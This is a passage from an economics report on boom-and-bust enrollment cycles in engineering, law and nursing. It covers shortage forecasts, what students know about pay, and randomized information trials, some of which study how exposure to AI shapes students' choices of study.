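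The other main result, which is easier to interpret, is that each additional traineeship, fellowship or research assistantship funded by NIH brought in about one more new student that year. This probably reflects the universities' choices as much as the students'. Laboratories rely on doctoral students to do the research, so a new grant lets them offer more places, and people who would otherwise have missed out can enroll. A student might accept a funded place while knowing that the job market is poor, because the funding lowers the cost of trying. So enrollment can rise with research money even if no one has formed a view about jobs six years ahead.

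### Engineers and scientists who skip the queue

US universities couldn't wait six years for more researchers, so they hired postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after the doctorate). Blume-Kohout and Clack show that foreigners on temporary visas met most of the new demand. As a result, by the time Americans who began a doctorate during the boom finished, others had filled many of the jobs that attracted them.

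This supports the National Academy of Engineering's argument that immigration lets a market adjust within about a year. That argument is based on how the visa system works, and the biomedical case adds an observed example, though from a different field. The engineering figures are also consistent with the argument. First-year enrollment more than doubled between 1973 and 1982, but the largest change between 1990 and 2002 was a rise of about 26 percent over eight years. Smaller shocks to demand or more far-sighted students could also explain the calmer period. At the workshop, critics of Ryoo and Rosen's model pointed out that it didn't explicitly include immigration, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

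Kuehn and Salzman (2018) report in *The Engineering Labor Market* that between a fifth and a quarter of people working as engineers have a college degree in another subject, and nearly 12 percent have no degree. In 2013, only 38 percent of people with an engineering bachelor's degree said they were working as engineers. When pay rises, employers can recruit people without engineering degrees and engineering graduates who aren't working as engineers. This shortens both the shortage and the period of high pay that a freshman hopes to reach.

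### Should governments subsidize students ahead of demand?

Ryoo and Rosen concluded that subsidies to build technical talent ahead of demand are misplaced unless officials know more about the future market than the people in it. If students already take future demand into account, a subsidy mostly attracts people who would not have chosen the field for its expected pay.

Part of this conclusion holds even if students are backward-looking. In the previous section's worked example, a jump in demand raised pay to $78,000, and 74,400 students enrolled when the new balance needed 68,000. A subsidy then, while employers were complaining of a shortage, would have made the glut worse. One training lag later, pay of $63,600 attracted only 62,900 students. A subsidy that brought in another 5,100 would have put the market in balance when they graduated. Officials could do this without predicting any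 new change in demand, but they would have to know how many students the balance required. They would also have to spend public money on engineering students while engineers' pay was falling, which would be hard to defend.

The federal government paid for about half of US R&D in the 1980s, so it should have known more than students did about where demand was going. The NIH expansion shows that such knowledge isn't enough. Congress controlled the budget that drove demand, but the same grants that created research jobs also paid for more students, who were still looking for work after the growth had stopped. An official who trusted Syverson's forecast in 1988 would have expected engineering enrollment to recover by itself, just before a long decline. Neither case involved a subsidy designed to get ahead of demand, but both suggest that officials would need much better forecasts to do more good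 than harm.

If students are backward-looking, better information is an alternative to subsidies. Neugart calculated that giving German students information on future pay would bring considerable gains. Someone would still have to produce a pay forecast that stayed accurate after students had acted on it.

### What enrollment records can settle

Pay and enrollment records are good evidence that students respond to the job market, and respond strongly when a change lasts, but they are much weaker evidence of what students were thinking. First-year engineering enrollment had only three clear peaks between 1948 and 2000, so fifty years of data contain very few independent cases. National totals also combine students who check salaries, students who worry about competition and students who would choose engineering anyway, and many different mixtures of these could produce the same totals.

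Engineering contains several labor markets. Kuehn and Salzman found that petroleum engineers' pay rose sharply between 2005 and 2014, while pay for civil, industrial and mechanical engineers rose very little after inflation. Yet first-year engineering enrollment grew every year from 2006 to 2015, by 46 percent in total, according to the National Science Board's *Undergraduate enrollment in engineering and engineering technology programs* (2018). Engineers' own pay doesn't explain that growth, but worse prospects in other fields after the 2008 recession might, since Syverson had found that enrollment depends on engineers' pay compared with other graduates'.

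A cleaner test would need an event that changes future demand but not current pay, such as a large research program that the government announces years before it starts hiring. If enrollment rose after the announcement, at least some students would be looking ahead. Such events are rare, and the National Academies point out that turning points in demand show up in the data only years after they happen. A more direct test is to ask students what they expect to earn and then see what they choose.

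## Law and nursing: cycles shaped by admissions, licensing and forecasts

Lawyers and nurses need a license, and in the United States almost all of them get it by finishing an approved program. Employers can't fill a gap with people from other degrees, as they can in engineering, so both fields should be more prone to cobweb cycles. Only law has had a big swing in enrollment lately, though. Nursing schools have turned away qualified applicants for more than twenty years, in both booms and recessions. A famous forecast of a nursing shortage was also badly wrong, perhaps partly because people believed it.

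### Two accounts of the market for lawyers

Freeman (1975) applied the cobweb model to lawyers in *Legal Cobwebs*, a year before publishing the engineering paper. Law school takes three years, so in this model lawyers' pay should peak about every six years. Law schools had just admitted some very large classes, and many people feared these graduates would drive pay down.

The economist Peter Pashigian offered an alternative account in 1977. He argued that lawyers can earn unusually high pay for years because law schools add places slowly, so the number of lawyers rises gradually to the level that demand supports without overshooting it.

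The two accounts differ over who sets the size of the class. If students set it, a rise in pay quickly produces a bigger class and then lower pay, while if schools set it, the rise mostly produces more rejected applicants. But Pashigian's mechanism can only hold enrollment down. When fewer people apply, a school has to shrink its class or admit weaker students, and US law schools did both after 2010.

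### The fall after 2010

The American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, counts first-year students every fall.

| Fall | First-year law students |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 52,500 |
| 2011 | 48,700 |
| 2012 | 44,500 |
| 2013 | 39,700 |
| 2015 | 37,100 |

The law school class that entered in 2010 was the largest ever, and the one that entered in 2015 was 29 percent smaller. The job market had weakened before enrollment fell. The National Association for Law Placement (NALP), which surveys graduates about nine months after they finish, found that 91.9 percent of the class of 2007 had jobs of some kind, compared with 85.6 percent of the class of 2011. Between those two classes, the share in jobs that require a law license fell from 77 to 65 percent. Median starting pay fell from $72,000 for the class of 2009 to $60,000 for the class of 2011.

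Law school enrollment rose in 2009 and 2010, although new lawyers were already struggling and a simple cobweb model would have predicted a fall. Enrollment probably rose because other jobs for college graduates had become scarce too, and students could wait in law school for the job market to improve. In Freeman's engineering model, enrollment likewise rises when other professions pay less. Students who entered law school in 2010 to wait out the weak job market graduated in 2013, when the market for new lawyers was still poor.

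Cost also put applicants off. A commenter quoted in *Dynamic Markets* (2013), a post on the legal business blog Adam Smith, Esq., blamed the rise in tuition since 1975 as well as the lack of jobs. The commenter pointed to the University of Iowa, which had kept its admissions standards, cut its class size and announced lower tuition.

Michael Simkovic, a law professor, argued in a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2015) that new lawyers always do badly in recessions, so one bad stretch is weak evidence of lasting decline. Many people at the time had concluded that the legal profession had changed for good, and Simkovic compared their argument to predicting permanent climate change from the difference between summer and winter.

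Employment rates did recover, which favors Simkovic, but classes also shrank, so the rates could have risen without any growth in demand. For example, if 100 graduates compete for 65 legal jobs, 65 percent find one. If the class shrinks by 29 percent and the number of jobs stays the same, 92 percent do.

### Whether students could have timed law school

McIntyre and Simkovic (2017), in *Timing Law School*, tested whether applicants could have known when to enroll. They compared the earnings of law graduates with those of people who had only a bachelor's degree, and asked what predicted the difference. Unemployment in the year of graduation predicted it for graduates in the middle and upper part of the pay range, but only for about four years. Nothing applicants could see before they enrolled predicted unemployment or starting pay when they finished. The openings projected by the Bureau of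 Labor Statistics didn't predict the earnings advantage either.

The stakes of timing law school were also fairly small. According to ABA Journal's *Why time law school?*, graduating when unemployment is high lowers the degree's lifetime value by about $30,000. Tipping the Scales' *Law School* reports a swing of roughly 10 percent in the present value of lifetime earnings. That would be far more than $30,000 for most lawyers, so the percentage may refer to the extra earnings from the degree. Even someone who could foresee a better market would lose a year of a lawyer's pay for each year they waited, which would cancel the gain for many people.

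Simkovic explained on Leiter Reports (2016) that graduating with a smaller class did not raise the earnings advantage of a law degree, no matter how the two researchers defined class size. This result contradicts the central step of the cobweb model, in which a small cohort earns more.

There are at least two possible reasons. New lawyers join a large existing workforce, so one class barely changes the total. A small class may also be weaker. Spurr (2015), in *The Market for Lawyers Revisited*, found in data from 1981 to 2012 that the quality of new lawyers, judged by dropout rates and average scores on part of the bar exam, responds strongly to demand for legal services. If strong applicants go elsewhere in a slump, the next class is both smaller and weaker, and the drop in quality could hide the effect of the smaller size.

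These findings are averages over ordinary business cycles, so they don't show that law school is a safe choice for everyone. The Georgetown CEW, a research center on education and work, found that the highest earnings from a law degree are concentrated at a handful of schools, so which school admits a student may matter more than the year.

### Law applicants since ChatGPT

First-year law school enrollment stayed near 38,000 for most of the decade after 2015. It jumped to about 42,700 in 2021, fell back, and was about 39,700 in 2024. The number of applicants rose by nearly a fifth for fall 2025, but enrollment grew much less, as Pashigian would have expected. Early applicant counts for fall 2026 were higher again.

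The large class that entered law school in 2021 graduated in 2024, and NALP found that more than nine in ten had jobs within about ten months. That fits McIntyre and Simkovic's finding that large classes don't fare worse because of their size. It is only weak evidence that AI has not hurt junior lawyers, because large firms chose many of these graduates without knowing what AI could do. LSAC, which runs the law school admission test, and NALP explain that large firms hire mainly through summer programs between the second and third years, and that 96 to 98 percent of participants receive job offers. For decades, firms picked those students just before the second year began, which for the class of 2024 was the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

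Firms have since moved much of their recruiting into the first year of law school. A firm that picks a student in spring 2026 has to estimate how many beginners it will need in fall 2028, which is almost as hard as the student's own forecast. If AI takes over document review, legal research and first drafts, which make up much of beginners' work, firms could cut their 2028 intake before the change shows up in any employment figure. They could also keep hiring if cheaper legal work brings in enough new clients. Graduate outcomes through 2024 don't show which is more likely.

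The rise in applications looks like the start of a cobweb, since students are responding to several good years for new lawyers. But a cobweb also requires large classes to lower pay, and the evidence that they do so in law is poor. The closer parallel is 2010, when many people entered law school partly because other jobs were hard to find, then met weak demand when they graduated.

### A shortage forecast for 2020

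The nursing forecast began with the age of nurses. Buerhaus, Staiger and Auerbach (2000), in *Implications of an Aging Registered Nurse Workforce*, used Census Bureau surveys of 60,386 working nurses from 1973 to 1998. Their model multiplies three numbers:

nurses of age *a* born in year *b* = population(*a*, *b*) × cohort effect(*b*) × age effect(*a*)

The population term is the number of people of a given age born in a given year. The cohort effect is how likely people born in that year are to work as nurses, and the age effect is how much nurses tend to work at each age. The researchers counted nurses as full-time equivalents, so two half-time nurses count as one.

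Women born around 1955 had gone into nursing in record numbers, but women born later had more careers open to them. A forecast based on this trend showed about 35 percent fewer 45-year-old nurses in 2015 than in 2000. As the older group retired, the workforce would start to shrink in 2012. By 2020 it would be no larger than in 2000, and nearly 20 percent below the number the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that projects the health workforce, thought the country would need. Five years before this forecast, a commission on the health professions had expected too many nurses.

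In a test using only data up to 1988, the method predicted that the workforce would grow 43 percent by 1998, and it actually grew 35 percent. HRSA's 1988 projection had an average squared error more than five times as large as the method's.

The forecast's weak point was the cohort effect for people too young to have started work. The researchers gave everyone born after 1975 the average for people born from 1971 to 1975. When they tested this assumption, raising entry by 10 percent added only 4.5 percent to the projected 2020 workforce, because most of the nurses of 2020 were already working. To avoid a shortage, every new cohort would have to enter nursing at the rate of those born in the 1950s.

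People born in the 1980s went well past that rate. The number of nurses aged 23 to 26 fell from over 190,000 in 1979 to 102,000 in 2002. Auerbach, Buerhaus and Staiger (2011) reported in *Registered Nurse Supply Grows Faster Than Projected Amid Surge In New Entrants* that it had risen 62 percent by 2009, to about 165,000. They kept updating their forecast.

| Forecast published | Nurses expected in 2020 | Shortage expected |
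|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.05 million | 760,000 in 2020 |
| 2007 | 2.47 million | 340,000 in 2020 |
| 2009 | not given | 260,000 in 2025 |
| 2015 | 2.96 million | 128,000 in 2025 |

The first two shortages are based on the same estimate of demand, which HRSA had raised to 2.8 million nurses in 2002. The figures for 2000 and 2007 come from *Better Late Than Never* (Auerbach, Buerhaus and Staiger, 2007), the 2009 shortage from *The Recent Surge In Nurse Employment* (Buerhaus, Auerbach and Staiger, 2009), and the last row from *Will the RN Workforce Weather the Retirement of the Baby Boomers?* (Auerbach, Buerhaus and Staiger, 2015).

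In 2019 the country had 3.19 million nurses, by a slightly different count, and the pandemic cut that number by less than 2 percent over the next two years. The forecast made in 2000 was therefore too low by more than a million. HRSA also underestimated the need for nurses, since employers hired several hundred thousand more than it had projected.

### How far the forecast defeated itself

Auerbach gave a simple explanation in an interview printed with the 2011 article: "We forecast a problem, and it got fixed." *Improving Nursing Workforce Forecasts* (Auerbach, Chattopadhyay, Zangaro and colleagues, 2017), which had two co-authors from the federal agency HRSA, supports a version of this. It describes the early forecasts as "instrumental" in the public and private efforts behind a doubling of nursing enrollment between 2002 and 2012. If so, the forecasts were self-defeating in a beneficial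 way, because they drew students into nursing, whereas a forecast of low pay keeps students out of a field.

This claim deserves some suspicion because it comes from the people who made the forecasts, and their own data show that much of the error had another source. Auerbach and colleagues traced about half of the gap between the old and new projections to people who became nurses in their late twenties and thirties, a trend that began in the late 1990s, before the forecast was published. The model was based on data showing few young nurses among people born in the 1970s, and it projected that there would always be few. But people in that generation were entering nursing later, often through two-year degrees or accelerated programs for those who already had a bachelor's in another field.

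The rest of the gap came from the surge in nurses aged 23 to 26. The forecast could have contributed only to the later part of that surge, through people who chose nursing after hearing about the shortage, because someone who was 23 in 2003 and had taken a four-year degree would have enrolled around 1998. Johnson & Johnson began its national campaign to recruit nurses in early 2002, and Auerbach and colleagues pointed out that most people it persuaded would not yet have been working by 2005.

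Students also had reasons to choose nursing that needed no forecast. In 2001, hospitals already had an estimated 126,000 full-time nursing posts unfilled and 13 percent of nursing jobs vacant. Buerhaus, Staiger and Auerbach (2004), in *New Signs Of A Strengthening U.S. Nurse Labor Market?*, credited the growth in nurse employment to higher wages and high unemployment elsewhere as well as to recruitment campaigns. A student with backward-looking expectations would have seen rising pay and plenty of vacancies and made the same choice as one who had read the forecast.

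Recessions also increased the number of working nurses. Buerhaus and colleagues found that between 1981 and 2008, hospital nurse employment grew by 5.3 percent a year when the economy was weak and 1.0 percent when it was strong. About 70 percent of nurses are married, and many went back to work or took more hours when a spouse lost a job or risked losing one. This mostly explains why older nurses returned. Nurses over 50 accounted for 77 percent of employment growth from 2001 to 2008, and many of the young entrants had begun training before the recession began in December 2007. The 2001 recession may still have influenced them, and by 2015 the same researchers credited two recessions along with the campaigns.

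Immigration and later retirement also enlarged the nursing workforce. Foreign-born nurses accounted for a third of its growth between 2001 and 2008. Auerbach, Buerhaus and Staiger (2014), in *Registered nurses are delaying retirement*, cited later retirement as another reason the workforce had exceeded their forecasts, although they gave more weight to new graduates.

The forecast probably affected institutions the most. Nursing schools were already rejecting qualified people, so a campaign that only made nursing more popular would have led to more rejections. Entry-level bachelor's programs grew from 20,000 seats in 2000 to nearly 65,000 in 2010, and federal money for nursing education tripled from $80 million in 2001 to $240 million in 2010. Forecasts of a shortage gave officials, hospitals and universities a reason to pay for this expansion. Nobody can say how many of the seats would have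 been added without the forecasts, because no similar profession or country faced the same shortage without a warning.

Students who responded to the warning didn't necessarily find work easily. Auerbach and colleagues noted in 2011 that new graduates had more trouble getting jobs when the recession brought older nurses back. The long-run case for nursing was sound, but in 2009 hospitals filled their posts with people who already had licenses.

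### Why nursing classes don't follow pay

A nursing school needs instructors with graduate degrees and hospitals or clinics where students can treat patients under supervision. Instructors can supervise only a few students at a time on a ward, and a hospital can take only a limited number of groups. When nurses' pay rises, more people want to train, but schools can find it harder to hire instructors to teach them, because a nurse with a graduate degree can usually earn more by treating patients.

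Entry-level bachelor's programs in nursing turned away 16,000 qualified applicants in 2003 and 55,000 in 2010, even as the number of seats grew. In 2019, bachelor's and graduate programs rejected 80,407 qualified applicants because they lacked faculty, clinical sites, classrooms and supervising nurses, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Nurses, hospital systems stretched thin amid ongoing national nursing shortage*.

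Limited school places change the cobweb model a good deal. In the earlier example, demand rises, pay jumps from $60,000 to $78,000, and 74,400 students want to enter a field that needs 68,000. Suppose schools can offer only 62,000 places at first and add 2,000 in each training lag.

| Training lags after demand rises | Want to enter | Places | Pay of graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74,400 | 62,000 | $76,000 |
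| 2 | 72,800 | 64,000 | $74,000 |
| 3 | 71,200 | 66,000 | $72,000 |
| 4 | 69,600 | 68,000 | $70,000 |

Pay falls steadily to its new balance and never drops below it, whereas without the limit it would have fallen to $63,600 after one lag. But the limit also prolongs the shortage for employers and keeps out thousands of people who wanted to enter the field. If fewer people apply, schools can still fill their classes from the queue of applicants they would have rejected.

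The stability isn't guaranteed. If schools had kept adding places after the fourth lag, the model would not have produced an immediate glut, because students would have stopped enrolling when pay fell. But if demand had dropped while the last classes were training, limits on entry would not have helped the students already enrolled.

### Current nursing forecasts

Forecasters still disagree about whether there will be enough nurses, even over short periods. By 2015, HRSA had forecast a surplus of 300,000 nurses in 2025, Auerbach and colleagues a shortage of 128,000 in the same year, and another group a shortage of about 800,000 by 2030.

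The first two forecasts differed mostly because they counted new nurses differently. HRSA counted everyone educated in the United States who took the licensing exam for the first time, about 150,000 people a year. Auerbach and colleagues estimated entry from the number of nurses in surveys and got 100,000 to 120,000. They checked both methods against 2007 to 2013, when about 620,000 nurses joined the workforce. Counting exam takers gave 850,000, and their own model gave 580,000. Some new graduates work part-time or not at all, so counting exam takers overstates supply. But when they later ran their model on data up to 2012, it underestimated the workforce's growth to 2022, because more people entered training and nurses in their sixties worked more.

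Recent shocks can also mislead forecasters. In April 2022, after nurse employment had fallen sharply, Auerbach, Buerhaus and colleagues warned of a worrying drop in young nurses (*Health Policy Researchers Warn of Ominously Growing RN Shortage*, Healthcare Innovation, 2022). Employment then grew by 222,000 between 2021 and 2023. In *Projecting the Future Registered Nurse Workforce After the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), the team expects 4.56 million nurses in 2035, close to its pre-pandemic forecast, and thinks an overall shortage is less likely than it had seemed.

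HRSA's projections are more pessimistic, and they have changed between releases. Its *Nursing Workforce Projections Factsheet* projects that supply will meet 98 percent of demand for registered nurses in 2030 and 100 percent in 2035. Its *Nursing Projections Factsheet* (2024) projects that supply will meet only 90 percent of demand in 2026, a gap of about 350,000. The latest release, *Nurse Workforce Projections, 2023-2038* (2025), puts the gap at 267,330 in 2028, according to the *Nursing Shortage Factsheet* from the American Association of Colleges of Nursing (AACN), which represents the schools that would train the additional nurses.

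Part of the difference may come from the starting year. HRSA's *Nursing Model Components* (2024) describes a model that starts with every nurse working in a base year and adds new entrants, so a base year during the pandemic would lower the whole projection. HRSA's supply figure for 2026 is 3.04 million, below the 3.06 million that Auerbach and colleagues counted in 2022–23. Their count excludes nurse practitioners and other advanced nurses, whom HRSA lists separately.

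Local nursing shortages can also be much larger than the national one. AONL, an organization of nursing leaders, reports in *HRSA predicts nursing shortage through 2037* that HRSA expected 2027 shortages of 24 percent outside metropolitan areas and 7 percent within them. A student willing to work in a rural hospital therefore faces a different job market from one who wants to work in a big city.

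Enrollment in bachelor's nursing programs fell slightly in 2022 but has since grown, by about 5 percent in 2024. Graduates must then pass the licensing exam. The number of US-trained students taking it for the first time rose from 154,000 in 2016 to 185,000 in 2021, but the pass rate fell from 88 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2022. The number who passed hardly changed, so enrollment alone would have overstated the number of new nurses.

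### Which rules make cycles larger

Law schools can grow and shrink easily because a lecture course can take another forty students and, unlike nurse training, doesn't need hospital wards. Applicants may have a degree in any subject, so many people can respond within a year, and entry rises and falls with the job market and conditions elsewhere. Few people can become lawyers any other way, so employers who want more of them mostly have to wait three years for new graduates or hire from each other.

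In nursing, by contrast, schools can't expand quickly, but the workforce can, through longer hours, later retirement, returning nurses and immigration. This helps hospitals in a shortage and makes the supply of nurses less dependent on any one class of students. It is worse for new nurses, because the added labor comes from people who already have experience.

The rules also change what effect a forecast can have. Warning law applicants of a glut could shrink the next class directly, because they are free to choose another field. Warning of a nursing shortage produces more nurses only if someone pays for teachers and clinical places, which may take years. Forecasts of nursing supply therefore need to include the training capacity that universities and governments will add, and in 2000 the researchers could not have known that seats would triple.

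## What students know about pay and how information changes their choices

Economists have also asked students what they know about pay. Some have run experiments, giving a random group of students accurate figures and then tracking what they chose. Most students know pay by field only roughly, and correcting them usually changes their choices only a little.

### How accurate students' estimates are

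Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, asked 488 undergraduates at New York University to estimate the average full-time earnings of 30-year-olds with different degrees. The average guess for economics and business graduates was 31 percent too high for women and 17 percent too high for men. The guesses also varied widely. For men with those degrees, the median guess was $76,500, but 5 percent of students guessed $10,000 or less and 5 percent guessed $150,000 or more.

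In *Major Malfunction*, Conlon (2021) found that undergraduates at a US state university underestimated salaries by major on average, again with large differences between individuals. In *Information Asymmetry in Job Search*, Jiang and Zen (2023) found that students still misjudged pay in their final year. Among 1,100 seniors at the University of California, Berkeley, some overestimated and others underestimated what Berkeley graduates in their major earned.

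Finnish high school students knew more about pay, by their own account. In *Post-Secondary Education and Information on Labor Market Prospects* (2020), Kerr, Pekkarinen and colleagues had final-year students look up what 30- to 34-year-olds with their preferred degree earned. About 19 percent said the figure was lower than they had expected, 18 percent said it was higher, and the rest said it was about right. The students answered after seeing the figure, so they may have overstated how much they already knew.

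| Students' first choice | Average annual pay at 30–34 | Had expected more | Had expected less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | €31,356 | 57% | 5% |
| Education | €27,364 | 37% | 5% |
| Nursing (polytechnic) | €26,736 | 19% | 8% |
| Law | €49,224 | 8% | 13% |
| Engineering (university) | €50,148 | 8% | 27% |
| Medicine | €56,716 | 4% | 25% |
| Business (university) | €51,444 | 4% | 31% |

Students who chose low-paid fields were more often disappointed, and those who chose high-paid fields were more often pleased. They seem to have known roughly which fields paid well but underestimated how much pay differed between fields.

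Students know even less about how easy it will be to find work. De Koning, Dur and Fouarge (2026), in *Correcting Beliefs about Job Opportunities and Wages*, asked Dutch pupils aged 13 to 16 to rate the job opportunities in five occupations that interested them. When two occupations had different prospects, pupils ranked them correctly 30 percent of the time, ranked them in the wrong order 26 percent of the time, and rated them equal the rest of the time. They were most overoptimistic about the occupation they liked best.

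*What Jobs Come to Mind?* (Conlon and Patel, 2023) found that US freshmen also greatly overestimate how often a major leads to its typical job, such as counselor for psychology or journalist for journalism. A student who makes this mistake will misread even an accurate figure for a major's average pay as the pay for its typical job.

### Separating pay from taste

Students who expect to earn a lot in a field often like it too, so comparing one student with another exaggerates the effect of pay. To get around this, Wiswall and Zafar asked each student twice for their expected pay in each field and their chance of graduating in it. Between the two rounds, they showed the students what graduates really earned. Their basic equation, slightly simplified, is:

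ln(p / p₀) = taste + β·ln(w / w₀)

Here p is the chance that a student gives of graduating in a field, and w is what the student expects to earn at 30 with that degree. The same quantities for the humanities are p₀ and w₀. Taste is how much the student prefers the field to the humanities for reasons other than pay, and β is the response to pay. If taste stays the same between the two rounds, subtracting the first answer from the second removes it:

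change in ln(p / p₀) = β × change in ln(w / w₀)

When Wiswall and Zafar compared different students, β was about 1.6, so a student who expected 1 percent more relative pay in a field reported a 1.6 percent higher relative chance of choosing it. When they compared each student's two answers, β fell to 0.15, which was not statistically different from zero. Excluding students who had revised their expected pay by more than $50,000 raised it to 0.28. Students' tastes therefore account for most of the apparent effect of pay. In a fuller model with lifetime earnings and risk, 1 percent more pay in every year of a career raised the chance of choosing a major by only 0.04 to 0.06 percent.

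Freeman's rule of thumb was that a lasting 1 percent rise in a field's pay raises supply by 3 to 4 percent. If the NYU figure held for everyone, students would respond too weakly to produce a cobweb, which doesn't fit well with engineering's history. The NYU students had already started college, and many had probably settled on a field. Freshmen and sophomores responded nearly twice as strongly as the whole sample in the comparison of each student's two answers. A real rise in pay also comes with more vacancies and more recruiting, which a survey can't reproduce.

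Students also change their own expected pay only slightly when they learn a field's average pay. For every 1 percent by which they had underestimated average pay in a field, the NYU students raised their own expected pay by 0.08 percent. A student who learned that business graduates earn 20 percent more than they had thought would therefore expect to earn 1.6 percent more. This small change makes sense if students know things about their own ability and plans that an average leaves out.

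Yet about two-thirds of the students changed their stated chance of graduating in at least one field, which such small revisions can hardly explain. One possible reason is that information draws attention to a field. In Conlon's experiment, students who received salary information about a field were nine percentage points, or 16 percent, more likely to major in it. De Koning and colleagues point out that this happened regardless of the information's content, and that the majors students chose didn't have higher expected earnings. Publishing salaries may therefore draw some students to a field even if it doesn't pay more.

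### A forecast in Dutch schools and a snapshot in Finnish ones

The Dutch experiment is unusual because it gave students forecasts of job opportunities. It covered 28,186 pupils in 243 schools that prepare them for vocational training, and it ran within a career-orientation program that schools already used. After a test, each pupil picked five occupations from a personal shortlist of twenty. The researchers randomly assigned whole schools to three groups. One group received no information, another saw forecasts for the five occupations, and the last saw the forecasts and hourly wages. The forecasts came from a research center at Maastricht University and compared expected supply and demand for workers six years ahead, about when the pupils would start work.

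Pupils who received information spent only 14 to 24 seconds longer on the exercise. Up to 7.9 percent of them changed their favorite occupation during the session, compared with about 5.7 percent of the control group. The researchers then followed 9,305 pupils in official records for up to seven years. Informed pupils started vocational programs with hourly wages 1.1 to 1.4 percent higher and job opportunities up to 2.4 percent better. The improvement in job opportunities is less than a tenth of a step on a five-step scale. Informed pupils who had graduated by the end of that period still had better job opportunities, by up to 3.1 percent, although this result is weaker after correcting for the number of tests. The software cost about €2 per informed pupil, so even a small effect could be worth paying for.

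De Koning and colleagues measured each program's prospects with the same kind of figures they had shown the pupils. The experiment therefore shows that pupils will follow a forecast, but not whether those who followed it found work more easily. Most pupils who changed their choice switched between occupations in the same sector, so forecasts like these would do little to move people from, say, office work to health care.

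In the Finnish trial, Kerr and colleagues sorted 363 high schools into 97 groups of similar schools and invited one school from each group to take part. In November 2011, guidance counselors at the 64 schools that agreed taught a 45-minute class and handed out a leaflet listing current pay, employment rates and common occupations for 104 degrees. Students applied to universities and polytechnics the next spring. Those from invited and uninvited schools spread their applications across fields in almost the same way. The average pay of the programs where students enrolled was 0.6 percent lower for the invited schools, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

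The two trials conflict less than they seem to, because the Finnish results make it hard to rule out a gain as small as the Dutch one among students who attended the class. The Finnish estimate has a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, and a third of the invited schools never held the class, which dilutes any measured effect.

Students who learned that their first-choice field paid less than they had expected were less likely to apply to it. Among those Kerr and colleagues could trace, 67 percent still applied, compared with about 76 percent of the others. But only about 12 percent of students in the invited schools received news that might have changed their plans. Most students already had a field in mind, and many liked it for reasons other than money. Nursing attracted 15 percent of all applications and admitted 9 percent of its applicants, while polytechnic engineering,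 where average pay was more than 50 percent higher, admitted 26 percent. Universities agree the number of places with the government, so even if students change their minds, the number of graduates in each field may stay the same.

The timing of the information also matters, and earlier isn't always better. The Dutch pupils responded most in the next-to-last year of school. A year earlier, they still had to choose their school subjects, but the information had little effect on that choice or on the programs they entered later.

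### Experiments on AI and study choice

By 2026, nearly half of college students had considered changing majors because of AI, according to *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* (Poets&Quants for Undergrads), but a poll can't show what they would do with better information. *Adapting to AI* (Chuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test this on 3,000 undergraduates at a large US state university. Half will explore an interactive chart that ranks occupations by their exposure to generative AI and talk to a chatbot based on Anthropic's Claude. The others will see the same occupations in alphabetical groups and talk to a chatbot that gives ordinary career advice. The researchers will link the students' answers to their course choices, majors, graduation and later jobs, and the trial runs until 2036. The April 2026 registration contains no results.

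The plan is strong because it measures what students do and because the control group spends as much time on the task as the treatment group. It may still miss small effects. The researchers expect to detect an effect of 0.072 standard deviations, but with 1,500 students in each group, an effect of that size would be statistically significant only about half the time, unless they can use the students' earlier answers to reduce the noise. For a choice that half the students make, an effect would need to be about five percentage points to show up reliably, which is larger than most of the effects in the Dutch and Finnish trials.

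Researchers have registered several similar trials. *Career Choices under Incomplete Information* gives students in Germany figures on labor demand and AI exposure for their field and will link their answers to job records. Huang, Mao and Shi (2026), in *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*, assign whole high school classrooms to learn about AI's possible effects or to receive general advice on majors. Backes-Gellner, Palffy and Theiler (2026), in *Information intervention on „AI use in occupations“ and occupational interest*, show Swiss teenagers hypothetical apprenticeships and measure their interest, which is easier to change than their choice of training.

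All of these trials depend on the quality of the AI information. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared six sets of exposure scores and found that they differed markedly, so the advice a student gets could depend on which set a researcher picked. Most of the scores also rise with pay, so a student who simply avoids exposed occupations will usually give up some income.

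### When everyone gets the same information

These experiments can't test the common assumption that better-informed students would make enrollment steadier, because they inform only a small part of a cohort. One Dutch pupil who switches to an occupation with good prospects barely affects those prospects, but if every pupil saw the forecast, enough might switch to make it wrong. Dutch decisions about whether institutions may open new programs also rely partly on these forecasts, so students and schools could respond to the same forecast at the same time.

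In the earlier worked example, a rise in demand lifts pay from $60,000 to $78,000, and the new balance is $70,000. Suppose students notice only half of any change in pay from $60,000, in line with the Finnish students who underestimated the gaps between fields. They expect $69,000, so 67,200 of them enroll, and pay falls to $70,800 when they graduate. If a website instead shows everyone current pay, the full cobweb returns and pay falls to $63,600.

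The table gives pay in thousands of dollars. An accurate forecast here is one that turns out to be right after students have acted on it.

| Training lags after demand rises | Students notice half the change | Everyone sees current pay | Half see current pay, half believe an accurate forecast | Everyone believes an accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| 1 | 70.8 | 63.6 | 67.7 | 70.0 |
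| 2 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 72.5 | 65.9 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| 4 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 70.0 |

Poor information makes the swings smaller, but it also keeps employers short of graduates. Pay settles about $2,900 above the balance because students never learn how well the field pays. Showing everyone current pay would eventually end the shortage, but only after much larger swings.

A forecast can reduce the swings without leaving a shortage. If a share f of students believe an accurate forecast and the rest expect current pay to last, each gap between pay and its balance equals the previous gap multiplied by

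−bd(1 − f) / (1 + bdf)

where b·d, as before, is 0.8. The multiplier is −0.8 if nobody believes the forecast, −0.29 if half do, and zero if everyone does. But the right forecast also depends on f. It is $70,000 if everyone will believe it and $67,700 if half will, so the forecaster has to predict the audience as well as the demand.

When students all rely on the same forecast, they also share its errors. Suppose the forecaster overestimates demand, setting a at 150 when it is really 138. The forecast is then $76,700, and if everyone believes it, 73,300 students enroll and earn $64,700. That is only slightly better than if they had all used current pay as their forecast. When students make their own forecasts, some guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel out.

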